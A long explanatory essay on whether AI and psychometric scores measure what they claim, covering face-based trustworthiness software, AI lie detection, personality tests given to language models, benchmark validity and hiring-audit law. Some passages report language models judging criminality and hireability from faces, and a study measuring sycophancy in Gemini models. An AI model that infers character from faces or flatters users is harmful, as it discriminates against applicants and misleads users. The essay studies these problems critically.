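On generated faces that the researchers had held back, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the intended level. On 768 photographs of real people, they correlated at only 0.22 with observers' ratings. At that level, the software's predictions would match observers' ratings on which of two people looks more trustworthy only about 57% of the time. Safra and colleagues point out that the generated faces had no hair or skin texture, which also affect people's impressions. This is a reasonable explanation for the weaker correlation, but it means the software leaves out part of what makes a face look trustworthy.

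The observers' ratings need checking too. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* criticises the common practice of reporting one figure for agreement, usually Cronbach's alpha, and then using only each face's average rating. Alpha can be high even when observers disagree a lot. If any two observers' ratings correlate at just 0.2, the average of 100 observers still has a reliability of 0.96, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Another 100 observers would produce nearly the same averages, but one person's rating would still be a poor predictor of another's.

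Some of this disagreement is about what a trustworthy person looks like. In research described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, one participant imagined a smiling, middle-aged white woman with big eyes, while another imagined an older, rather stoic-looking Asian woman. People agreed more when the researchers named a task, but their idea of a trustworthy mechanic looked different from their idea of someone to trust with a child.

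Even perfect agreement would show only that observers share an impression. Futurism describes a model that can predict such impressions and alter a photo to make the person look more trustworthy. Joshua Peterson, one of its creators, wrote that the training data "not only contains bias, it deliberately reflects it". Such data is appropriate for studying first impressions. But if editing an applicant's photo raises his score, the score cannot measure his character, which hasn't changed.

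### Are trustworthy-looking people more trustworthy?

Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) used a game with real money to test the question in their paper's title, *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* A player could send 10 Swiss francs to a partner. The researchers tripled the money, and the partner decided how much of the 30 francs to send back. The researchers recorded the decisions of 31 partners, photographed the partners, and showed the photos to 131 new players at the University of Zurich.

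The players relied on the faces. They were more likely to send money when the researchers had altered a partner's photo to look more trustworthy than when they had altered it to look less so. But among the 56 players who saw unaltered photos, trust was not reliably related to how much the partners returned. These players' decisions over 31 rounds were worth 257 francs on average, compared with 260 for choosing at random and 310 for never sending anything. In a second experiment, 266 students earned more for predicting the partners' behaviour accurately, but their predictions were also unrelated to what the partners did.

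*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies and did find some accuracy, with a correlation of 0.14 across faces between perceived and actual trustworthiness. The Zurich experiments do not contradict this, because the 56 players judged only 31 faces, even though they made 1,736 decisions. With so few faces, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or higher to have an 80% chance of being detected.

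A correlation of 0.14 would hardly help the woman with the spare room. If she always chose the more trustworthy-looking of two applicants, she would pick the more trustworthy one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin. Foo and colleagues also consider this accuracy too low for practical use. Software that copies observers imperfectly would probably do worse. If a program's scores correlated at 0.22 with observers' impressions and contained no other information about behaviour, their expected correlation with behaviour would be 0.22 × 0.14, or about 0.03.

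Jaeger and colleagues also mention a theoretical reason to expect low accuracy. If some facial feature were a reliable sign of honesty, selfish people who had it could take advantage of everyone's trust, and the feature would become less reliable.

### Trustworthy faces in historical portraits

Safra and colleagues built their software to study history. They applied it to 1,962 English portraits from 1505 to 2016 and to 4,106 portraits from 19 Western European countries. In both collections, the scores rose over time and were higher when GDP per person was higher. In the original abstract, they wrote that this rise in "trustworthiness" paralleled a decline in violence and the rise of democratic values.

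In *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, Spanton and Guest (2022) objected that the article confused looking trustworthy with trusting behaviour. They also found little support for the claims in the article's abstract. The article reported no main analysis of violence, and the association with democracy was not significant in one collection and disappeared in the other after adjustment for time. The generated faces were all white, and the observers came mostly from modern Western societies, so people in the sixteenth century might have judged the portraits differently.

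Spanton and Guest's most serious charge was that the software automated physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces, which was a core part of Nazi ideology. This objection is strong against using such scores to judge individuals, but weaker against research that treats them only as predictions of observers' impressions. Spanton and Guest warn, however, that someone could misuse the same software.

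*Author Correction* (Safra, Chevallier and colleagues, 2022) changed "trustworthiness" to "perceived trustworthiness" throughout the article, including the title, and removed mentions of violence and democracy from the abstract. The new wording makes clear that the software estimates how trustworthy a face looks. However, the corrected article still uses the scores as a proxy for social trust, how far people in a society trust one another. This assumes that sitters wanted to look trustworthy because their society valued trust. A change in the fashion for smiling could have produced the same trend.

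To support the proxy, the researchers analysed 2,277 Instagram selfies from six cities. Scores were higher in places where surveys found more trust. But the surveys gave only one level of trust for each country, so the analysis effectively compares six places. It also adjusted for each city's latitude and longitude. With three city-level variables and only six cities, a chance pattern could easily look convincing.

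The trend may also depend on the choice of portraits. *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust* (Guillou, Safra and Baumard, 2023) analysed 966 portraits of European sovereigns, partly to rule out a growing share of middle-class sitters as the cause of the rise. Scores rose over time in this collection, but not in 2,291 portraits from the Palace of Versailles.

### What happens when chatbots judge faces?

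General-purpose AI models can also judge faces. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) describes 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 judgements. Dolan (2026), in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, reported that the models in these experiments used faces to decide who was competent or likely to commit crimes.

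In most of the experiments, a model had to choose between two computer-generated faces. The faces differed by two, four or six standard deviations in features that make people look trustworthy or competent. The table shows how often the model chose the face that the researchers expected from human ratings. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Model and question | Small difference | Medium difference | Large difference |
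|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: who is more trustworthy? | 53% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-4o: who is more likely to have committed a serious crime? | 53% | 62% | 91% |
| GPT-4o: whom should we hire or fund? | 48% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5: whom should we hire or fund? | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview: whom should we hire or fund? | 77% | 96% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: whom should we hire or fund? | 69% | 99% | 100% |

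The crimes were serial murder, human trafficking and running a Ponzi scheme. The other decisions were choosing a university president, a start-up to invest in and a manager for retirement savings. GPT-4o even picked monkeys that people had rated as nice as more trustworthy than "mean" ones 66% of the time.

The headline finding about criminality comes from GPT-4o alone, because the other three models answered questions only about competence, hiring and investment. Lehr and colleagues also selected crime questions that GPT-4o was willing to answer, so the results do not show how often it would refuse. They told the models to rely on instinct when unsure, which may have encouraged guessing, although guesses that ignored the faces would have come out near 50%.

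The human faces did not belong to real people, so no answer about their character could be correct. The experiments test whether models share people's impressions, and these four clearly did. All four are older than today's leading models, but the three newer than GPT-4o relied on faces more than it did when recommending whom to hire or fund.

The researchers suspect that GPT-4o also exaggerates human bias. The competence a face was meant to convey explained 81% of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings, but only 3.6% in people's. This comparison is hard to interpret because the human ratings came from many people with different opinions, while repeated runs of one model are more like asking the same person again. The model's consistency could still do harm, because an applicant whom one landlord dislikes on sight may now appeal to another, but landlords who all use the same model may all reject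 that applicant.

Lehr and colleagues think the models probably learned these impressions from written descriptions of people. Captioned images are another possible source. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) examined CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, and found that those trained on the largest dataset had the most human-like impressions for most attributes.

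Some developers have claimed to identify criminals from photographs. Bowyer, King and colleagues argue in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that any such attempt must fail and that the promising results are an illusion. For example, if the criminals' photos came from police files and the others from company websites, a program could appear to succeed by telling the two kinds of photo apart.

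### Can software detect lies?

A lie detector is meant to detect something narrower than trustworthiness, whether a person is being dishonest now. iBorderCtrl, a project with €4.5 million in European Union funding, tried this on travellers. They answered questions before reaching the border, and neural networks used tiny facial movements to classify their answers as truthful or deceptive. The result contributed to a risk estimate, and a border guard made the final decision.

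According to the news site The Intercept (2019), the developers tested the system on 32 people and reported 75% accuracy. If this means it was right about 24 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. The group also included fewer women than men and fewer Asian or Arab people than white Europeans. Suppose one traveller in 100 lies. Even if the system were right about 75% of both liars and truthful travellers, only about 3% of the people it flagged would be liars.

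A larger study would not by itself show that the system detects lying. The developers call the movements "microgestures" and have written that using them requires no psychological model of why the behaviour occurs. But without such a model, there is little reason to expect the movements to be specific to lying. A truthful traveller may be afraid of officials or struggling to answer in a foreign language, while a practised smuggler may be calm. Researchers would need to compare liars with truthful people who are equally nervous and find the questions equally difficult. The liars should also have something to lose, since a volunteer asked to lie may behave differently from a smuggler.

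People are not good at detecting lies either. In a 2006 review, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) tested AI models in *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*. The models recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. They judged most statements to be lies, so with equal numbers of lies and truths they would be right about 53% of the time.

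### Trust in an AI system

The woman with the spare room trusts the software if she believes the website's scores, and relies on it if she chooses a tenant because of them. Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and trustworthiness is a property of the software. Any combination of the three is possible. An employee may distrust software but rely on it because her manager insists, and a driver may trust a navigation app but ignore it because she enjoys the coastal road.

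In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. They proposed that it depends on the general inclination to trust of the person doing the trusting (the truster) and on three qualities the truster sees in the other party. Ability is competence at the task. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles the truster accepts.

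Ability applies easily to software, but the other two qualities assume motives. One solution is to ask whether the company has those qualities. If the website earns a fee for every completed letting, it may benefit from generous trust scores. Checking only the software's accuracy could miss this conflict of interest.

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable". They based the questionnaire on studies of which words people associate with trust, and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale.

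A later study, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), casts doubt on that conclusion. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people observe trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of a chatbot and a self-driving car. They found that trust and distrust were better treated as two constructs, so a single total can be the same for someone who feels both strongly and someone who feels neither. They also recommended improvements to the questionnaire and found better support for a newer one designed for AI. Another problem is that the older questionnaire includes the statement "I am familiar with the system", so a person's score can rise just because she has used the software for longer.

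Even a perfect trust questionnaire would measure only the user's attitude. Suppose an AI adviser answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and two users each accept 80 of its answers. The first accepts the 80 right answers. The second cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so she accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and rejects the other 16 right answers. Both users rely on the adviser equally often and may rate their trust in it at 6 out of 7, although only the first relies on it well.

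To tell whether people check an AI's advice or simply follow it, researchers can ask for their own answer before showing them the advice, then record whether they change it. They need to count the results separately for good and bad advice, because a person who always switches to the AI's answer will look excellent when the advice is good, and only the bad advice will show that she was not checking it.

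## Do psychological tests measure anything in a language model?

People answer questionnaires about how far they trust an AI system, but researchers also give questionnaires to the systems themselves. They ask a language model whether it is talkative or easily upset, add up the answers and report its personality. Here the model is being measured, but it can also be the measuring instrument, as when a company uses one to rate how frustrated its customers' emails are. Each use needs its own evidence, because a model could rate emails well without having a personality.

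### Personality questionnaires for models

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires on the Big Five traits, one with 300 statements and one with 44. It also gave them 11 tests of related attributes, such as aggression and creativity. For each statement, it recorded the model's most probable answer.

Reliability and validity coefficients require many test-takers who differ, but a model is only one test-taker. The researchers therefore told each model to answer as someone with a short biography, such as a person who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five versions of the answer scale to produce 1,250 profiles per model.

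Answers to statements about the same trait had to be consistent. The two questionnaires had to agree on each trait, and their correlations for the same trait had to exceed those for different traits by an average of at least 0.40. The questionnaire scores also had to correlate with the 11 other tests about as strongly as people's scores do.

| Model | Average correlation for the same trait | Margin over different traits |
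|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

All six base models, which had learned only to continue text, failed. Of the 12 models that developers had also trained to follow instructions, five reached the required margin, and larger models generally did better. All of these models are now old.

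GPT-4o's correlation of 0.90 means that when a biography leads it to answer like an extravert on one questionnaire, it usually does so on the other. This shows that GPT-4o can play a part consistently. Because the researchers calculated each correlation within a single model, the result does not show whether GPT-4o is more extraverted than another model.

The tests were also very similar, since all 13 asked the same model to rate statements. Campbell and Fiske would consider such agreement closer to reliability than to validity. A model that has learned that "talkative" and "the life of the party" describe the same sort of person could pass without having any trait. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly suspect that the models' skill at understanding language helps them imitate personality.

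### Answers that change with the order of the questions

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open-source models and shuffled the questions into 250 orders. Shuffling alone changed the answers. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting models reason before they answered usually made their answers less consistent.

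A model that answered 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once would have a standard deviation of 0.3 on that question. This variation is small, and averaging several questions would shrink it further if the errors were unrelated. But it could still change how models rank if their scores were close together, for example if every commercial assistant scored between 4.2 and 4.4 for agreeableness. Tosato and colleagues also contrast the models with people, whose view of themselves is fairly stable, but they did not give people the shuffled questionnaires.

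Another fault, giving the same answer to every statement, can make a model look more human than it is. Personality questionnaires contain reversed statements so that someone who agrees with everything does not get an extreme score. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "is talkative" and "is quiet", the scoring rule turns the second answer into a 2, and the model's average for extraversion is 3. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) reports that some instruction-tuned models repeat the same answer in this way. People's average scores in one large sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66, so such a model would appear to have a fairly ordinary personality.

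An earlier study by the same group found that models' answers also do not correlate with one another the way people's do, so the factor structure behind the questionnaire does not hold for models. Internal consistency can still be high, because it is calculated separately for the questions about each trait.

### Should models have their own tests?

Sühr and colleagues argue that treating a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait is an "ontological error". They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot had died.

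Psychologists choose and score a questionnaire's questions using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, which does not include language models. The construct may not transfer either, since personality describes how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to test measurement invariance between people and models before comparing their scores. If invariance does not hold, either the questionnaire does not work for models or personality works differently in them, if they have it at all.

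They also object that many studies could hardly have had a negative result. If a model's average test score resembles the human one, researchers call its personality human-like, and if it does not, they can say the model has a different personality.

To run an invariance test, researchers would have to decide what counts as one test-taker. In a human sample, each test-taker is a person. For language models, a test-taker could be a model, a biography given to a model, or a single conversation, and each choice could produce a different factor structure.

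One possible reply is that a trait score is useful if it predicts behaviour, whatever the trait really is. On the causal account of validity, a questionnaire measures agreeableness in a model only if the model has that attribute and it affects the answers. But a company choosing a customer-service model may only want to know whether a low agreeableness score predicts rude replies. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) defended the search for constructs in AI, human-like or not, partly because such constructs could predict performance on untested tasks. They also warned against simply reusing human tests, so their argument supports new tests at least as much as existing human ones.

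The evidence that questionnaire scores predict a model's behaviour is mixed. Serapio-García and colleagues told models to adopt traits at nine levels of intensity, using adjectives such as "talkative" and "anxious". The instructions changed both the questionnaire scores and the social media posts the models wrote. But the researchers already knew which traits they had asked for, so to show that the questionnaire adds anything, they would need to predict a model's behaviour better from its score than from its instructions alone. Sühr and colleagues cite a less favourable result, in which questionnaires designed for humans on sexism, racism and morality did not rank models in line with their behaviour in related tasks.

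Tests designed for language models are not necessarily better than human tests. Tosato and colleagues reworded human questions to suit models, for example replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", and the answers were just as unstable. This is only weak evidence against Sühr and colleagues' proposal, which is to start with constructs that suit AI rather than reword old questions.

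### Do benchmarks measure the abilities they name?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers often name it after an ability such as reasoning. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found contested or missing definitions in more than half. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes from such gaps that many benchmarks are largely useless. That conclusion goes further than the review's figures, because a benchmark without published evidence of validity may still measure what it is meant to measure.

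In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether "emotional intelligence" refers to a single ability in these models. They gave nine models questions about recognising and understanding emotions, and ranked the models by comparing pairs of their replies in emotional conversations. GPT-5 came second on the questions in both Chinese and English, but last in the Chinese conversations and second to last in the English ones.

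Part of this gap could come from the method, because the researchers tested understanding with questions and empathy with conversations. But GPT-5's results also varied greatly within the English conversations. It came second at helping users regulate their emotions and last at matching the emotion a user expressed, a difference that a single score for emotional intelligence would hide.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for the abilities behind a large set of leaderboard results. Other researchers had tried factor models, which explain the scores by a few latent abilities. But larger language models do better at almost everything, so scores on quite different tasks correlate, and a factor model can produce one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects model size. Computer scientists had instead condensed each model's benchmark scores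 into a few numbers and used these to predict its results on new tasks. Their main number also mostly reflected model size, and their method did not account for measurement error.

Kearns combined the two approaches and included model size. In the combined statistical model, size affects a language model's abilities, the abilities affect its scores, and each score also contains error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the combined model fitted the data better than the factor models when the comparison accounted for complexity. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than the computer scientists' method. This suggests that the estimated abilities are more than a summary of particular tasks. However, someone still has to name each ability, and good prediction does not show that the name is right.

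### Emotion without emotion words

A model that rates emotion in emails may be responding only to words such as "furious". The same doubt applies to the gratitude score in an earlier section.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this on six small open models by writing 96 scenes that each suggest one of eight emotions without naming it. One scene suggests grief through a table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee and a small urn. Each emotion appears in three topics, so a model could not identify grief just by detecting death. Keeman added 96 neutral texts on the same topics and compared the scenes with 80 texts that contain emotion words.

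Keeman then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal calculations. The probes separated emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly in all six models. To check whether the probes were just detecting vivid writing, Keeman tested one on 24 detailed but neutral texts. It classified none as emotional.

Identifying the particular emotion was slightly harder. With emotion words, the AUC was at least 0.999 in every model, but without them it ranged from 0.933 to 0.989, with the largest drops in the smallest models. These results are high, but they are closer to chance than the paper implies, because it gives 12.5% as the result of guessing, when guessing produces an AUC of 0.5.

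This is a good discriminant test because it rules out the most obvious rival explanation. Deleting the emotion words from existing texts would have been cleaner. Keeman wrote new texts instead, so the two sets also differ in authorship and style, which may account for some of the loss.

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, Keeman copied internal values from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another, and counted this as a success if the model's answer moved towards the emotion of the first text. It succeeded in every case where the texts had different emotions. This would suggest that the values carry the specific emotion, so it does not clearly support Keeman's conclusion that they carry only a general signal that something emotional is happening.

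### How labelling errors distort later findings

Suppose a company uses a model to label callers from two regions, north and south, as frustrated or not. In both regions, 20% of callers are frustrated, and the model labels 90% of them correctly. It also wrongly labels 5% of the other callers as frustrated in the north and 20% in the south, where it mistakes the local dialect for frustration.

The model will label 22% of northern callers and 34% of southern callers as frustrated. If both regions have the same number of calls, 88% of its labels are correct, but they show a false 12-point gap between two equally frustrated groups. Labelling more calls would only make the gap look more certain.

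*The Measurement Revolution?* describes a correction that uses a random sample of calls. Experts label the sample carefully according to a written definition, and the company calculates

corrected share = model's share for all calls + average of (expert's label − model's label) in the sample

where a frustrated call counts as 1 and any other call as 0. The table shows the result for very large numbers of calls, with 400 randomly chosen calls from each region that happen to reflect the model's error rates exactly.

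| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share for all calls | 22% | 34% |
| Calls in the sample that the model wrongly flagged | 16 | 64 |
| Frustrated calls in the sample that the model missed | 8 | 8 |
| Correction | −2 points | −14 points |
| Corrected share | 20% | 20% |
| Margin of error (95%) | 2.4 points | 3.9 points |

The false gap disappears without any improvement to the model, but the model's accuracy still affects precision. If the company used only the 400 expert labels, the margin of error would be 3.9 points in each region. Adding the model therefore reduces the margin in the north but not in the south. For yes-or-no labels, a couple of hundred expert labels are often enough if the model is reasonably accurate.

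The sample must be random, or at least give every call a known chance of selection. If the company checked only calls containing the word "angry", it would learn nothing about the model's errors on the other calls.

Comparing several models is a poor substitute for expert labels because language models learn from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes. If three models made independent errors, researchers could work out each one's error rates without expert labels, much as three indicators are enough to estimate a one-factor model. Another problem is that researchers can choose, even without meaning to, the model or prompt that gives the answer they hoped for. *The Measurement Revolution?* cites a study that repeated labelling tasks from 21 published papers and found that a few rewordings of the prompt could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

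The correction can only make the estimate agree with the experts' labels. If the experts also hear the southern dialect as irritation, the corrected figure will still be too high.

### When human raters disagree

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to measure sycophancy in eight Gemini models, including itself. It scored 8,830 replies to 350 prompts, some of which demanded praise or contained false claims. It rated each reply's sycophancy from 1 to 5 and judged whether the reply had challenged the user or gone along with them.

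Five people rated 73 of the replies to check the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with their combined verdicts at a kappa of 0.78, while pairs of people agreed at 0.58 on average. Keough left out one pair in which a rater had given every shared reply the same verdict, and including it lowers the average to 0.52.

The judge could agree with the raters' combined verdict better than the raters agreed with one another because combining ratings cancels out some individual errors. If one rater's reliability is roughly 0.58, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a combined reliability of 0.81 for three raters, about the number who rated each reply. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the raters had in common would then correlate with their combined verdict at only about √0.81, or 0.90, so the actual judge's 0.78 is good.

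The kappa is also very uncertain. The human raters considered only nine of the 73 replies sycophantic, and the judge missed three of those, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00. The raters were Keough and four relatives or acquaintances, who may share opinions that other people do not.

Agreement was much worse on how sycophantic a reply was. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.21 on the five-point scale, and the judge's scores correlated with their average rating at 0.23. The same rough calculation puts the ceiling for this correlation at about 0.67, so correcting for the raters' unreliability would raise it only to about 0.35.

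This matters because Keough's main findings use the five-point scale. When users demanded praise, a short instruction to put truth before agreement reduced the average score from 3.27 to 1.28. A drop this large is unlikely to be random error, although the judge could have a consistent bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, a difference too small to show, with such a judge, which model is more sycophantic.

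The people and the judge may also have been measuring different things. People's ratings of how far a reply flattered the user and how far it complied correlated at 0.71, so they treated the two as nearly the same. The judge's ratings of the same replies correlated at only 0.07, because it often rated a reply as flattering even when the model had refused. Three other language models also separated flattery from compliance, but their agreement may reflect similar training. Whoever defines the construct has to decide before scoring begins whether a polite, flattering refusal counts as sycophantic, because adding raters would not settle it.

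## Do laws and professional standards require evidence of validity?

A company can call a score "empathy" or "strategic thinking" without running any of the tests in the earlier sections, unless a rule or customer requires them. The table compares whether the main rules require evidence that a score measures the quality it is named after.

| Rule | Whom it applies to | Must anyone show that the score measures what it claims? |
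|---|---|---|
| *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) | Test developers and users, voluntarily | Yes, for each intended use |
| US Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Employers whose selection methods have an adverse impact on a group | Sometimes, but showing that the score predicts performance can be enough |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) | Employers and agencies that use automated hiring tools in the city | No |
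| EU AI Act, ban on inferring emotions | Employers, schools and their suppliers | No, because evidence would not lift the ban |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly developers, from December 2027 | Partly |

### Professional standards

Three American organisations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The *Standards* ask developers to state each intended interpretation and use of a score, and to support each with evidence. A company that sells one personality test for both coaching and hiring would therefore need evidence for both uses.

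The 2014 edition of the *Standards* is still current. NCME's *Testing Standards* explains that it took account of the growing role of technology, but it predates the language models that now score CVs. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named a committee to revise it. At a 2026 conference session, AERA and NCME were still inviting comments on the revision, including on workplace testing.

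The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology published guidance on AI-based hiring assessments in 2023. Under this guidance, scores should relate to the job, predict performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when people are assessed again, and be fair to different groups. Developers should also document their decisions so that others can check them. Humantic AI and Crystal, the two personality products in the hiring audit, would have had trouble meeting the consistency requirement.

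Neither document has legal force. Expert witnesses can cite them in court, but a vendor that ignores both may face no penalty unless its customers ask questions.

### The Uniform Guidelines of 1978

American employment law comes closer to requiring validation. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required applicants to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that this was illegal even without intent to discriminate, a principle called disparate-impact liability.

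Four federal agencies wrote the principle into the Uniform Guidelines in 1978. If a selection method has an adverse impact on a racial group or on one sex, the Guidelines treat it as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Adverse impact is usually judged by the four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

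The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. Suppose a company uses a "patience" score to hire call-centre staff:

- For criterion-related validity, the company shows that the score correlates with important behaviour at work, such as how well employees resolve complaints.
- For content validity, it shows that the test is a representative sample of the job, for instance because applicants answer realistic complaints.
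- For construct validity, it shows that the score measures patience and that patience is important for doing the job well.

Only the last of these directly answers the question in the table. A company with good criterion-related evidence could keep using the score even if the score measured vocabulary.

If a score has no adverse impact, the Guidelines do not require a validity study. An employer could legally base rejections on a useless test, as long as it rejected every group at a similar rate.

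### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can be biased.

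On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department went further when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. Its main argument is that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The opinion treats tests as "presumptively job-related" and would require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. If courts accepted this, an employer might be able to defend a patience test by giving a plausible explanation of why patience matters, without evidence that the score measures patience.

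Former leaders of the EEOC and other agencies disagree, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on one justice's separate opinion in the New Haven case, which no other justice joined.

The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, but agencies must still use job-related methods based on sound job analysis. The change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC withdrew its separate guidelines on affirmative action in July. By October, it had sent its proposal to rescind the Uniform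 Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Seyfarth says existing requirements stay in effect until the EEOC acts.

Withdrawing the Guidelines would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which since 1991 has required an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable. But without the Guidelines, an employer defending a test would have less official guidance on what evidence is enough.

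The best-known current case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it screens applicants for its clients. The ruling does not decide whether the software discriminates. If the plaintiffs prove a disparate impact, evidence of validity could become part of the defence.

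### How a random score can pass a bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent "bias audit" of automated hiring tools. Employers must have had one within the past year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates two figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

selection rate = people selected from the group / people in the group

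impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. People commonly compare the impact ratio with the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, though the law sets no minimum.

Suppose a vendor sells a "leadership potential" score that is really a random number. A thousand people apply, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and the software recommends the 500 with the highest scores.

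| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Recommended | 306 | 194 |
| Selection rate | 51% | 48.5% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The score's ratio is well above 0.8. With groups of this size, a random score would produce a ratio below 0.8 less than once in a thousand audits. The employer could truthfully publish that an independent auditor had examined the tool and found similar selection rates, even though the tool chooses candidates no better than chance.

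A valid test can also produce a low impact ratio. If a company hires typists using an accurate typing test, and one group has had less chance to learn to type, the ratio may be 0.7. The company may want to offer training or look for another method, but the low ratio does not show that the test fails to measure typing.

### The Stanford study

A bias audit can also miss the differences it is meant to find. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics's database. It then recommended applicants who scored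 above 0.5.

Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore 0.90, which is consistent with the company's earlier finding that no group fell below the threshold.

The researchers then examined each job separately, as the US guidelines do. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, after correcting for testing hundreds of jobs. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the jobs with enough data, and these jobs received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%.

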